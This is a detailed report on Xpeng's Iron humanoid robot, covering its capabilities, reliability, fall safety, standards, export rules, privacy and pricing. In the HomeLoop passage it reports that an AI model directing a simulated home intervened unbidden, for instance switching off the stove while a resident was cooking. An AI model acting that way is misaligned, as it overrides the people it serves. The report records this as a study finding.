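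A robot can do some steps of housework without using its hands. *PAIR* (2026) describes a simulated smart home in which a robot told to wash a shirt has to load the machine and close the door, but can then start the cycle over the network. About 60% of the requests in *PAIR* still need the robot to move or perceive something.

The vision-language-action model (VLA) then carries out each step, correcting its movements many times a second. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidy a bedroom in two minutes. Figure says this took thousands of consecutive correct decisions, which works out to at least 16 a second.

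Meanwhile, a whole-body controller adjusts the hips, knees and ankles to keep the robot upright as it reaches into the bottom rack.

Touch sensors in a robot's fingers can detect that a wet glass is slipping, so that the controller can tighten the grip. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single neural network that connects vision, touch and the robot's sense of its own joint positions to all of its motors. This makes it easier for the robot to adjust its legs in response to what its fingers feel, for example when a heavy pan turns out to be full.

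### How Iron is built to do it

Iron's software has three layers, according to TechWeb's *物理AI走向完整智能体竞争* (2026). System 2 interprets the goal and plans the task, System 1 chooses actions to suit the surroundings and the state of the body, and System 0 controls the joints in real time. System 2 also receives information about the body and the results of each action, so if a plate won't fit in the rack, the robot should be able to try another slot or move something out of the way.

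Xpeng's German release, *XPENG stellt die Turing Physical AI Architecture vor* (2026), gives VLA 3.0 as another name for this whole architecture. The number is a little misleading, because TechWeb reports that the model in System 1 is Xpeng's second-generation VLA. The results quoted for that model come from cars, so they don't show how well it can handle household objects. Driver assistance accounted for more than half of the distance driven in the month the model was released, and Xpeng has tested the model on roads in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

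Xpeng also says it has made training this model 10 to 12 times faster. This would help Iron learn chores only if Xpeng had enough data on handling objects and a good way to test the results.

The three Turing chips are rated at 2,250 TOPS in total, about 45 times the 50 TOPS that Live Science gives for a new laptop. The robot can therefore run a model equivalent to Meta's Llama 3.2, a 2024 family of language models, without an internet connection. Local computing is useful in a kitchen because a glass may slip before a distant server replies, but the robot also needs good training to avoid dropping it.

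Iron's arms have joint modules that control force as well as position, and its touch sensors are meant to detect contact, friction and slipping. Gasgoo adds that the robot is designed to keep its grip during a collision, which would help if somebody bumped into it while it was carrying plates. But He Xiaopeng thinks the hands' abilities are at an early stage, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he sees touch as the main remaining difficulty.

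The number of touch points on each fingertip would tell us far more about how sensitive the hands are than the total of more than 1,500. If Xpeng spread 1,500 points evenly over a body with the surface area of an adult, about 1.7 square metres, there would be one for every 11 square centimetres, an area much larger than a fingertip. Xpeng has presumably put the points closer together in the hands.

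The training data are similarly hard to judge. Xpeng's count of 250 scenarios and 15 job types doesn't include the hours recorded or the number of kitchens used. A scenario could be emptying a sink or answering a customer's question about a car. Figure has given more detail about Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. ifanr reports that each 1,000 hours of video contains 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. According to TechWeb, Xpeng trains on physical robots, so its data can include forces, which ordinary video doesn't record.

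The showroom work may add a little to this, since Xinhua reported in September that Iron's first duties should include inspections and handling small items as well as receiving visitors.

### How small mistakes add up

A chore usually fails if any necessary step fails. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, it will complete a 20-step chore about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). At 95% per step, the figure falls to about 36%. A robot that performs one step well in a video can therefore still fail often at whole chores.

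A robot is much more likely to finish a chore if it can detect a mistake and try again. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right, detects four out of five of its mistakes and retries each of those once, again with a 95% chance of success. Its success rate per step becomes 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), or 98.8%, and it completes the 20-step chore about 79% of the time.

| Share of mistakes noticed and retried once | 20-step chore, 99% per step | 20-step chore, 95% per step |
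|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| Half | 90% | 59% |
| Four in five | 96% | 79% |
| All | Over 99% | 95% |

A clumsy robot that notices most of its mistakes can therefore do nearly as well as one that makes a fifth as many but notices none. This is a good reason to value touch sensors and a reliable check after each step. But the calculation is optimistic in assuming that every mistake can be fixed. Trying again won't help once the robot has washed a red sock with white shirts.

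*PhyAgentOS* (2026) measured the effect of checking and retrying in simulated kitchens. Its software examined the scene after an attempt and could issue a recovery instruction, without resetting the kitchen or retraining the model. With π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence, the success rate across 250 attempts rose from 17.6% to 26.8%. Two other models improved from 35.6% to 42.8% and from 34.0% to 42.4%.

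All of those tests came from the RoboCasa365 benchmark. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) explains that the benchmark's usual selection has 90 attempts at single skills and 160 at multi-step chores. If *PhyAgentOS* used the same mix, π0.5 completed 7 of the 160 multi-step attempts at first and 16 after retries, so 90% still failed. Some of the gain may have come from the checker, which could overrule a judgement that a finished task was unfinished.

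A robot's mistakes can be easier to detect in a simulator than in a real kitchen. The RoboCasa365 set-up described in *Auriga Technical Report* provides live values for the conditions that define success, such as whether an object is in the right place. A real robot has to judge this from its cameras and fingers, and may get it wrong.

A video of one successful run doesn't show how reliable a robot is. A robot running Figure's January 2026 model, Helix 02, unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher on video in four minutes, performing 61 actions in a row without human intervention. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts it needed. By the same arithmetic, if any failed action ended the run, a robot that was 99% reliable at each action would complete it about once in two tries, while one that was 95% reliable would need about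 23 tries on average.

### What happens in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argued that the biggest challenge in robotics, more than agility, was getting even a simple task right in a new place or with new objects. The company had trained its model on data from about 104 homes, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI. In homes it had not seen, the model performed nearly as well as one trained in the test homes, although the robot often failed on its first try.

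*π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's newer model, from April 2026, can follow instructions for multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances in places it has not seen. The model also enabled a robot to fold laundry without having seen that task before. If this works widely, a maker such as Xpeng would not need to collect a full set of examples for every chore on every new robot body.

The clearest result for a humanoid comes from Figure's trial, in which its robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. ifanr reports that they succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes. Figure rented the homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and left the sofas, beds and folding surfaces as they were. The result could differ in a small flat in Guangzhou, where a robot would have less room to turn.

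腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房* describes strict scoring. In one task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. In another, it had to fold the towels completely and put them in a basket. To make a bed, it had to pull the pillows and the corners of the cover into the top third of the bed and leave the bed flat. Any safety intervention by a person also counted as a failure.

Figure had trained the robots on these three chores elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. Being able to do familiar chores in a new home is a weaker claim than being able to do any chore on request, but it is still important because a buyer would expect a robot that can make one bed to make another.

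The strict scoring also makes 56% understate the robot's usefulness to an owner in some ways. A robot that put away 14 of 15 toys failed the test, though most parents would be grateful for the help. To complete the living-room task 56% of the time with 14 toys, a robot needs to handle each toy correctly about 96% of the time. To complete it nine times in ten, it would need to handle each toy correctly more than 99% of the time. Figure's rate is an average over three chores, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how much more reliable a robot must become even after it handles most objects correctly.

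Speed is less of a problem. In Figure's videos, the robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half and took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026). When it missed its last object in the living room, it changed its angle and tried again. Recoveries like this improve the result of the calculation above. Nobody was steering the robot, but a person did hand it the basket.

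Figure also found that the model's errors in predicting its next movement fell smoothly as the company repeatedly doubled the amount of human video, up to eight times the initial amount. This supports its plan to collect much more. Better predictions should help robots finish more chores, but the trend doesn't show how much data a robot would need to finish, say, 95% of them.

Academic tests on physical robots are smaller. *SimVLA* (2026) trained a two-armed robot on wheels in simulation, then tried it in a mock kitchen, a pantry and one real home. The tasks included putting a mug in a sink and pouring from a bottle into a mug. A version of the software tested in all three places made 180 attempts, only 20 of them in the home. The paper's experiments ran to 2,120 attempts in total, but testing in people's homes is slow, and researchers have to reset the room every time.

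*ω-0* (2026) tested a humanoid ten times on each of several short chores. The robot wiped all the marks off a table nine times out of ten, and put an apple in a drawer and closed the drawer nine times out of ten. The one failure in the drawer task came from missing a single stage out of 40. These results are encouraging for a humanoid, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish a robot that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 95%.

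Researchers can vary the setting much more in simulated homes. *HomeLoop* (2026) had Gemma, an open AI model from Google, direct a simulated robot and smart-home devices through domestic tasks. In ten other homes, Gemma passed 42.0% of 174 combinations of home and task, compared with 60.3% for the same tasks in the main test house. A scripted program had completed all 174, so all were possible. Gemma also intervened when it shouldn't have in 15 cases in the other homes, but never in the main house. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes with that task.

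The drop matters for Iron because it came from planning and coordination rather than dexterity. Even if Xpeng fixed every weakness in Iron's hands, the robot could still misjudge what is happening in an unfamiliar kitchen.

RoboCasa365 tests the handling of objects in more detail, using a simulated arm on a wheeled base. *ZimaBlue* (2026) averaged a 78.1% success rate on single skills such as opening a drawer or turning on a tap. On longer chores, attempted 50 times each, its success rate ranged from 90% for scrubbing a chopping board to 6% for packing identical lunches. In July, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reported an average of 57.4% on the benchmark, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. Xiaomi had trained that model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. Given that much progress within a year, these rates may not be lasting limits.

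| Test | Robot | Chores | Setting | Attempts | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's home trial | Humanoid | Tidying, towels, beds | 30 real homes, all unfamiliar | 420 | 56% |
| *ω-0* | Humanoid | Wiping a table | Physical test | 10 | 90% |
| *ZimaBlue* | Arm on wheels | Loading a dishwasher | Simulated kitchens | 50 | 54% |
| *HomeLoop* | Robot and smart-home devices | Domestic assistance and safety | Ten further simulated homes | 174 | 42% |

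The robots can't be ranked by the rates in the table, because wiping marks off one tabletop is a much smaller job than tidying a stranger's living room. Only Figure's test had a humanoid do whole chores in many real homes, but the company ran that test itself.

### Laundry, dishes and cleaning compared

Folding simple laundry is the closest of the three to working reliably. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. DYNA Robotics, which sells to businesses, had a robot fold more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. It succeeded 99.4% of the time and worked at roughly 60% of a person's speed. A family's laundry is less uniform than napkins, however. Jeans took a robot at least ten times as long as a person, and an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long.

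That slowness may not bother an owner who is out at work. At Figure's pace of four towels in a little over five minutes, a robot with Iron's battery could fold nearly 70 towels before recharging.

Folding is also only the last part of the laundry. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tested a humanoid on an earlier part: gathering clothes from a bed, walking to a washing machine, putting them in and closing the lid. The paper identifies the changing shape of the clothes as the main difficulty, because the robot can't rely on finding the same place to grip twice. The researchers collected their training data from three starting positions within about 30 cm of the centre of the bed, so they would need a further test to establish whether the robot could do the same in another bedroom.

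Cleaning jobs vary widely in difficulty. Wiping a flat table is one of the easier ones, because the cloth doesn't have to land in an exact spot and the robot can go over a patch again. *ZimaBlue* scored 66% at rinsing a sink in simulation. Tidying up beforehand is harder. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* points out that objects lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves narrow paths, and the robot often has to free a hand in the middle of a job.

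The names of benchmark tasks can make cleaning robots sound more capable than they are. In *RoboColosseum* (2026), which tests physical robots outside the laboratory, one task with the instruction "Clean the table" requires the robot to sweep two tissues into a dustpan within 30 seconds. This is a fair test of using two tools together, but most people would expect cleaning a table to involve more.

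Dishes look the hardest because they are wet, breakable and often stacked, and a robot has to judge whether food has stuck to them. *ZimaBlue* loaded the simulated dishwasher in 54% of attempts. On physical robots, Rivière and Denain considered Figure's dishwasher demonstration the most complete available in February, but noted that it left out small cutlery and had not been repeated in new kitchens. Nobody had tested how a robot handles a nearly full machine or dried food. Rivière and Denain rated kitchen cleaning as having "significant limits in lab" and rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying "validated in lab", one step higher on their five-step scale.

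In an older test, reported in *RoboChallenge* (2025), a robot running π0.5 completed only 10% of its attempts to clear a dining table but earned an average of 58.5 points out of 100 for its progress. It did much of the work but usually left something undone. Such a robot would save a household some effort if somebody finished the job.

The same test suggests that the first household robots will do best with a short list of chores. π0.5 averaged 43.7% when the researchers trained it separately for each task, but 17.7% when one version did them all. Newer models have narrowed this kind of gap, and *π0.7* claims that its model matches more specialised ones at jobs such as operating an espresso machine. Iron could also switch between several specialised skills, and Xpeng's planned platform for downloadable skills would suit that approach.

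Of the two chores mentioned in coverage of Brian Gu's forecast, folding towels is much more plausible for Iron by 2028 than washing dishes. Washing dishes would require more dexterity, and also more reliability, because mistakes can break them.

### What Iron itself has shown

The only public evidence of Iron doing housework is still the short video with the books and the drink. *SimVLA* included pouring among its five test tasks, repeated each task 20 times in a mock kitchen and scored every attempt, whereas Xpeng has released only a video of Iron succeeding. Iron has shown more as a guide, with an earlier version giving Electrek a tour of Xpeng's headquarters in November 2025, which is good preparation for showroom work.

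No independent test of Iron on housework seems to exist as of early December 2026. Reports of its laundry, dishwashing or cleaning skills are based on what Xpeng's executives and representatives expect it to do. Iron isn't necessarily worse than Figure's robot. Xpeng may have good unreleased results from its mock-up home, or it may have concentrated on greeting customers because that is the robot's first job.

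A useful test could be small. If Iron loaded a dishwasher successfully ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as about 74%. Xpeng would need 29 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was above 90%. It could run that test in a few days in employees' kitchens, with an outside observer counting the failures and any times a person helped the robot.

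## Safety, privacy and the law for a walking robot at home

A two-legged robot can fall over, and a 62 kg machine like Iron could seriously injure a person underneath it. Xpeng has described several safeguards, but the standards that might be used to test them are unfinished or do not cover homes.

### Why switching it off can make it fall

When somebody hits the emergency stop on an industrial arm, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays safely where it is. A wheeled robot such as GigaAI's S1 can also stay upright when it loses power. A robot on two legs can stand still only while its centre of mass is above the patch of floor under and between its feet, and that patch shrinks to a single footprint with every step. The motors therefore have to keep correcting the robot's posture, and it can fall if the battery or the computer fails.

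*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, calls this "managed instability". It warns that a humanoid weighing 60 kg or more could fall or slump onto a pet, a toddler or an elderly person and trap them.

The energy of a fall is the robot's weight multiplied by the distance its centre of mass drops. Xpeng does not seem to have published the height of Iron's centre of mass. If it is 0.9 m above the floor when the robot stands, a little over half its height, and 0.1 m when it lies flat, the drop is 0.8 m and the energy is 62 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.8 m, or about 490 joules. A 10 kg sack dropped from 5 m would land with the same energy. Iron walking at 1 m a second would have about 31 joules of kinetic energy, so a fall is much more dangerous than a bump.

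If Iron fell over without bending, its head would hit the floor at about 25 km/h. From a slight lean, the fall would take just over a second. An alert adult might step clear in that time, but a toddler or someone using a walking frame probably wouldn't. This is close to the worst case, because a robot that folds at the knees and hips loses some energy in its joints, and a person would rarely take the whole impact.

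### Xpeng's safety measures

According to Gasgoo, Iron has a balance-control system to steady it when it becomes unstable and two communication channels in case one fails. It also has "rear-view safety", presumably a way of detecting people behind it. That would be useful in a kitchen, where a child or a dog could be behind the robot when it steps back.

Iron runs a self-check after a fall. Gasgoo doesn't explain what the check covers, but it presumably looks for damage before the robot moves again. This could prevent a second accident, such as a cracked knee giving way on the next step, but it wouldn't help anyone hurt in the first fall.

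Xpeng lets people intervene through an app, physical buttons, or a remote control with an emergency stop. Each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses. The app needs a phone and a working connection, pressing the buttons puts a person within reach of a robot that may be about to fall, and the remote can be misplaced.

What Iron does when told to stop is less clear. If it cuts the power to its motors, it may collapse. If it freezes but keeps balancing, its motors stay on, which doesn't help if a faulty motor caused the problem. It could also kneel or sit before switching off, but that takes time and needs working computers. The right response depends on the situation. The robot should let go at once if it has trapped a child's arm, but it should not go limp while leaning over a cot.

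Iron's ability to keep its grip during a collision would protect a stack of plates but could injure someone whose fingers were in the robot's hand, so the software has to tell the two situations apart.

The soft covering should make ordinary bumps less painful. Such coverings were unusual until recently. In September 2025, Prather and Keller found that every humanoid except those made by 1X and Clone was covered in hard metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. But padding gives limited protection in a fall. Stopping the robot over 2 cm instead of 2 mm cuts the average force to a tenth, but absorbing all 490 joules of the fall's energy within 2 cm would still take an average force of about 24,500 newtons, roughly the weight of two and a half tonnes. The force in a real fall would be lower because the body lands in parts. Even so, making the robot lighter would help more than thickening its skin.

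The solid-state battery addresses fire, not falling. It could reduce the danger if a fall damages the battery pack.

As of early December 2026, no independent test of any of these measures seems to have been published. Xpeng's planned store trial could be a good test of the balance control. A household robot that worked three hours a day and fell once every 1,000 hours would fall about once a year. To be reasonably confident that Iron falls less often than that, Xpeng would need about 3,000 hours without a fall. Eight robots working eight hours a day would take 47 days, well within the trial's planned length. The result would apply only to level showroom floors, so Xpeng would need further tests with rugs, thresholds and toys.

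### Standards for homes and standards for balance

The main international safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, from 2014. BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-2*, a guide to using the standard, lists three types of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. An Iron doing housework would best fit the mobile servant category. The standard deals mainly with hazards to people, but also covers pets and property where appropriate (ISO, 2014).

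A consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body, lists falling over, collisions, navigation errors and wrong decisions by the robot among the risks a manufacturer should assess. The standard can therefore apply to a walking humanoid. But assessing a risk doesn't mean the robot has passed a set test, such as staying upright when a person of a given weight leans on it.

ISO has been revising ISO 13482 to cover service robots in personal and commercial use. The revision includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. It reached the final-draft stage on 24 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/FDIS 13482*, and ISO still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute,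 objects that the update sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement.

A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, specifically covers robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO limits it to industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and explicitly excludes household robots. Xpeng's showrooms would also fall outside its scope. The standard was a committee draft in June 2026, a fairly early stage, and DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* dates the start of the European version to January. Any household counterpart would probably come later.

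ISO has also begun drafting safety rules common to industrial and service robots. The working draft recognises that people of any age or ability may use a service robot, but it excludes robots that ISO 13482 already covers, so it is unlikely to fill the gap.

According to Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations*, China is the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for humanoids, HEIS 2026, which certifies the robot's intelligence. North American rules instead certify the workplace and the job. A grade for intelligence could help a buyer judge whether Iron understands instructions, but not how likely it is to trip over a rug.

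| Standard | Scope | Latest known state | Walking robot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published | Covered in general terms |
| ISO 13482, revised | Personal and commercial service robots | Final draft, June 2026 | Covered, but without set limits, according to Lee |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft, June 2026 | Excluded |
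| HEIS 2026 | Humanoids in China | Published | Certifies intelligence; fall limits unclear |

None of the ISO texts appears to set a specific test for a walking humanoid around children or frail people. Prather and Keller consider elder care one of the highest-stakes uses and want new standards for both elder care and childcare. They rate the physical risks of reception work as modest, which supports Xpeng's decision to begin in showrooms. For general home assistants, they leave physical safety out of the top risks and put more weight on privacy, hacking and overreliance. That is hard to reconcile with their warning about toddlers, since a general assistant may well work in a home with one.

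Iron's appearance could increase the safety risk. Prather and Keller expect a lifelike body to encourage people to trust a robot beyond its abilities, and He Xiaopeng wants Iron to look, stand and behave like a human, though not to mimic people exactly. A child who thinks of Iron as a person may hug its leg or hang from its arm, and the robot would have to keep its balance in either case.

The gap in the standards doesn't prevent Xpeng from selling Iron to households, but the company has to make more of the safety case itself, and buyers and insurers have no common test for comparing Iron with NEO.

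### Product law in Europe and China

He Xiaopeng said in Paris in October that Xpeng would begin promoting Iron in Europe in the second half of 2027, according to TechNode's *XPENG plans humanoid robot deliveries in 2027 and European rollout* (2026). The EU's new Machinery Regulation should be in force by then, as it applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026) gives 14 January, the date first published in the regulation and later corrected to the 20th.

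The EU has postponed part of its AI Act but doesn't seem to have postponed the regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws in July. It delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for certain listed uses and by 12 months for AI in certain regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

The amendment also changed which law governs the AI inside a machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that leaves the detail to each sector's own law, to avoid overlaps. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body. The European Commission can still add AI safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation (Northern Ireland's Department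 for the Economy, 2026), so Xpeng could face new requirements for Iron's software after it starts selling the robot in Europe.

The regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have "self-evolving behaviour". If Iron's balance control or its detection of people falls into that category, Xpeng can't certify that system itself. A model that changes only when Xpeng sends an update may or may not count as self-evolving. The regulation also might not cover a version sold only for homes, because it excludes some household appliances that other EU laws cover.

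Following a standard is usually the easiest way to show that a product complies. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a product built to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. In September 2025, the Serbian standards institute's *naSRPS EN ISO 13482* linked the draft of ISO 13482 to the Machinery Regulation but did not mark it as listed. Unless the EU has listed the standard since, Xpeng will need to justify more of Iron's design with its own evidence.

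In China, where Iron will start work, the Civil Code makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. An injured family can make a claim after an accident, but the rule does not require the robot to pass a test before sale. It is unclear whether Chinese regulators will require one for humanoids in homes.

### China's export controls

Xpeng also has to satisfy Chinese rules to export its robots. On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration announced export controls on some legged robots and related technology, citing national security. From 29 December, exporters will need a licence for the controlled items.

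A walking robot can fall under the controls by meeting any one of seven thresholds, including a weight of at least 80 kg at its rated load, a top speed of 20 km/h, a range of 15 km and the ability to jump 60 cm. A report on 东方财富网 interpreted the rules as exempting light civilian machines.

A note in the announcement exempts two-legged robots unless they can be joined together into a controlled machine. Based on the published details, Iron should therefore be exempt regardless of the thresholds, even if a later version is heavier or faster.

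Xpeng reached the same conclusion the next day. A senior powertrain director wrote on Weibo that the company had checked Iron against the rules and that exports of complete robots would be unaffected, according to Sina Tech's *小鹏高管回应腿式机器人出口管制* (2026). 东方财富网 attributes the statement to Gu Jie, a vice-president. Exporters must still declare the exact figures for goods that come close to the thresholds, and customs can hold a shipment while it checks them.

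The statement is less clear about software. The controls cover operating systems, simulation software, model-training systems and platforms connecting robots to the cloud, if these are specially designed for legged robots of any type. They also cover know-how about dexterous hands, sensors and interaction with people. The exemption for two-legged machines does not extend to these items.

Xpeng might therefore need licences to give foreign partners its development tools, and perhaps to send some updates to robots abroad. Waiting for a new skill would only annoy an owner, but a robot with a balance fault could be unsafe until the fix arrives. *China Imposes Export Controls on Legged Robots and Robot AI Software* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ministry has said it will approve qualifying applications, so delays are more likely than a ban.

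Spare joints should be easier to export, because the controls cover only powerful joints specially designed for controlled robots. Iron doesn't appear to be a controlled robot.

### Private data and the cloud

In November 2025, Xpeng promised that private data would not leave the robot, a commitment CGTN described as a fourth safety rule. The 2026 version adds a dedicated security key on the robot to protect this data. Xpeng's "strong edge, weak cloud" design makes the promise more believable, because a robot that does most of its computing on board has less need to send video to a server.

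Iron recognises faces and remembers conversations, and He Xiaopeng says it understands people better the longer they spend with it. After a year in a home, it could hold a map of the rooms and a record of who lives there, who visits and what they talk about. Keeping these data on the robot means that a break-in at one company server wouldn't expose thousands of families, but the data also go with the robot if it is sold, sent for repair or stolen. Encryption should stop a thief from reading them, though Xpeng would also need a reliable way to erase them.

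Even if Iron makes little use of the cloud, it could still send private images off the robot. Iron takes task lists through an app and reports abnormal conditions, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., so it might send an owner at work a picture of a pan left on the hob. Xpeng could encrypt the picture so that only the owner's phone can open it, but whether it does is unclear from the published accounts. It is also unclear what Xpeng counts as private data. Video of a bedroom surely qualifies, but the floor plan, the hours when nobody is home and the forces in the robot's fingers are less obvious cases.

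Outside developers will write some of Iron's abilities for the planned Skills Store, so Xpeng will have to limit what each skill can access, much as a phone does with apps. A skill for folding clothes, for example, needs the cameras but not the robot's memory of conversations.

Security matters for physical safety as well as privacy. Researchers have found flaws in consumer humanoids that could let an attacker take control, and others that sent data out without the owner's knowledge. There seem to be no public reports of such flaws in Iron, but also no public results from an independent security test. The emergency stop could itself be a risk if stopping Iron can make it fall, because an attacker who could send the stop command through the app could then topple the robot. Xpeng therefore has to make the command hard to fake from outside the room while keeping the stop easy for anyone in the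 room to use.

The privacy promise also limits how Xpeng can improve the robot. If Xpeng keeps its promise strictly, it can't train on what its robots record in customers' homes, as 1X and Tau do, and staff in Guangzhou can't see the problem when an Iron gets stuck in front of a dishwasher. Xpeng would have to make the robot more independent before selling it to families, or ask them to agree to exceptions, as 1X does.

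## What Iron will cost and who is likely to buy it

Xpeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, told Bloomberg in an interview published on 1 December 2026 that Iron will cost more than 300,000 yuan (about $45,000). He expects a profit margin of about 50% and thinks robots could earn the company more than cars within three to five years. The Business Times' *Chinese EV maker Xpeng says robots could overtake cars in profits* (2026) has the fullest English version of the interview. Some later articles date the remarks to 3 December, when the Securities Times published a short summary, *小鹏人形机器人定价将超30万元* (2026).

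### How firm the price is

A few days earlier, on 26 November, Brian Gu had hinted at a lower price, telling Bloomberg Television that the robot could cost close to the median selling price of an electric car, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. A Serbian account of the interview, *Humanoidni roboti koštaće makar koliko električni automobili* (2026), takes this to mean the median for Xpeng's own cars. Xpeng sold 118,390 cars for 21.63 billion yuan in the third quarter, an average of about 183,000 yuan each. He Xiaopeng's minimum price for Iron is 64% higher than that average.

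The two executives may have had different markets in mind. 澎湃新闻's *何小鹏：人形机器人单台毛利或远超汽车，四季度汽车业务目标月销6万台* reported that He Xiaopeng said in August that Xpeng's cars sold abroad for more than €40,000 on average. That is roughly 300,000 yuan, so the two prices would agree if Gu was thinking of foreign buyers. Gu may also have been giving a rough figure before Xpeng had settled the price. He Xiaopeng's figure is the better guide because it is newer and more specific.

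The 300,000 yuan price is only a minimum, and it is unclear how much software it includes. He Xiaopeng compared the robot's price with that of the GX, one of Xpeng's most expensive cars, but Gasgoo's *130,000 Yuan Price Cut, 25,000 Orders* shows how much the GX's price can change.

### What a 50% margin would mean

He Xiaopeng described the robot's margin as almost four times that of the car business. Xpeng's margin on cars was 13.1% in the third quarter, and four times that is 52%, so he almost certainly meant gross margin. This is the share of the price left after production costs but before research, marketing and administration. At that margin, a 300,000-yuan robot would leave about 150,000 yuan, roughly as much as six average Xpeng cars.

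His earlier remarks about costs fit this reading. According to 凤凰网's *小鹏人形机器人定价超30万元* (2026), he expected the hardware of early robots to cost about as much as a car's, with software making up as much as half of a robot's total cost but only 10% of a car's. An average Xpeng car costs about 159,000 yuan to make, so its hardware costs roughly 143,000 yuan. A robot with the same hardware cost would have a margin of 52% at a price of 300,000 yuan, if Xpeng counts software development as research. If the price also had to cover 143,000 yuan of software per robot, hardly any profit would remain.

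Xpeng therefore needs to spread its software costs over many robots. This year's robot research costs nearly 3 billion yuan, which equals the gross profit on about 20,000 Irons. He Xiaopeng told Sun that Iron should make a good profit within a year of entering mass production. If research spending stays at a similar level, Xpeng would have to sell more than 20,000 robots at the full margin in the first year to do that. This is possible under Gu's target of tens of thousands, but new products often fall short of their planned margin at first because the factory scraps more parts and the company repairs more units under warranty.

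The forecast that robots will overtake cars depends heavily on which figures Xpeng compares. The table uses the car business's third-quarter pace and an assumed price of 300,000 yuan and margin of 50% for every robot.

| Measure | Xpeng's cars, per year | Robots needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 11.3 billion yuan | About 76,000 |
| Sales revenue | 86.5 billion yuan | About 288,000 |
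| Number sold | About 474,000 | About 474,000 |

Xpeng could earn a gross profit of that size by 2031 if it can sell the robots, since 76,000 a year is about one and a half times what its present line could make running a single shift. But its car business is growing too. Xpeng expects to deliver at least 169,000 cars in the fourth quarter, and at that pace, with the same price and margin, it would have to sell about 108,000 robots a year to match the gross profit from cars.

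If He Xiaopeng meant net profit, the forecast is much less impressive, because even a small profit from robots would exceed that of a car business that makes none. The Wire China's *company in the news xpeng* (2026) reports that Xpeng made its first quarterly profit only at the end of 2025, and the company has since gone back to making losses.

In April, Gu spoke of robots overtaking cars within 10 to 20 years, according to Li and Carey (2026). That forecast is compatible with He Xiaopeng's much shorter one of three to five years if Gu meant sales, because robots would need to sell in far larger numbers to pass cars on that measure.

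### Subscriptions and the skills store

Buyers will probably keep paying after they receive the robot. Xpeng plans to charge for software and for "tokens", the units AI companies use to measure how much text, sound or image data a model processes. A token subscription would work somewhat like a mobile phone plan, with a monthly allowance or a charge for heavy use.

It isn't clear what the token fee would cover, because the customer has already bought the chips that do most of Iron's computing. It might cover only harder requests that the robot sends to a larger model in the cloud, or Xpeng might charge for the on-board models too. Charging for both would cost a busy shop much more than a family, though the shop could more easily pass the cost on.

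Xpeng also plans a store where partners can build and sell new skills. A museum might buy a skill for leading tours, and a hotel might buy one for checking in guests. The store could help Iron reach homes, because a company that knows a lot about laundry could write the folding software without building a robot. But developers usually write for products with many users, and few will spend a year on a dishwashing skill while nearly all Irons are in shops.

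He Xiaopeng told investors in August that each robot would bring in far more than Xpeng earns from a car, counting both the hardware sale and continuing software income. Xpeng will try something similar with its cars in 2027, when it begins charging a subscription for advanced driver assistance.

Xpeng doesn't seem to have published any subscription prices. At 500 yuan a month, a subscription would add 30,000 yuan over five years, a tenth of the minimum price, and at 2,000 yuan a month it would add 120,000 yuan. Buyers will also want to know what Iron can still do if they stop paying, because a robot that can walk and talk but no longer fold towels would be worth little to a family.

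### What the 98% figure covers

He Xiaopeng told Bloomberg that external commercial partners, rather than Xpeng itself, would use about 98% of the robots the company plans to make. 信報's *小鵬料機械人利潤5年內超過汽車*, a Hong Kong report of the interview, draws the same contrast.

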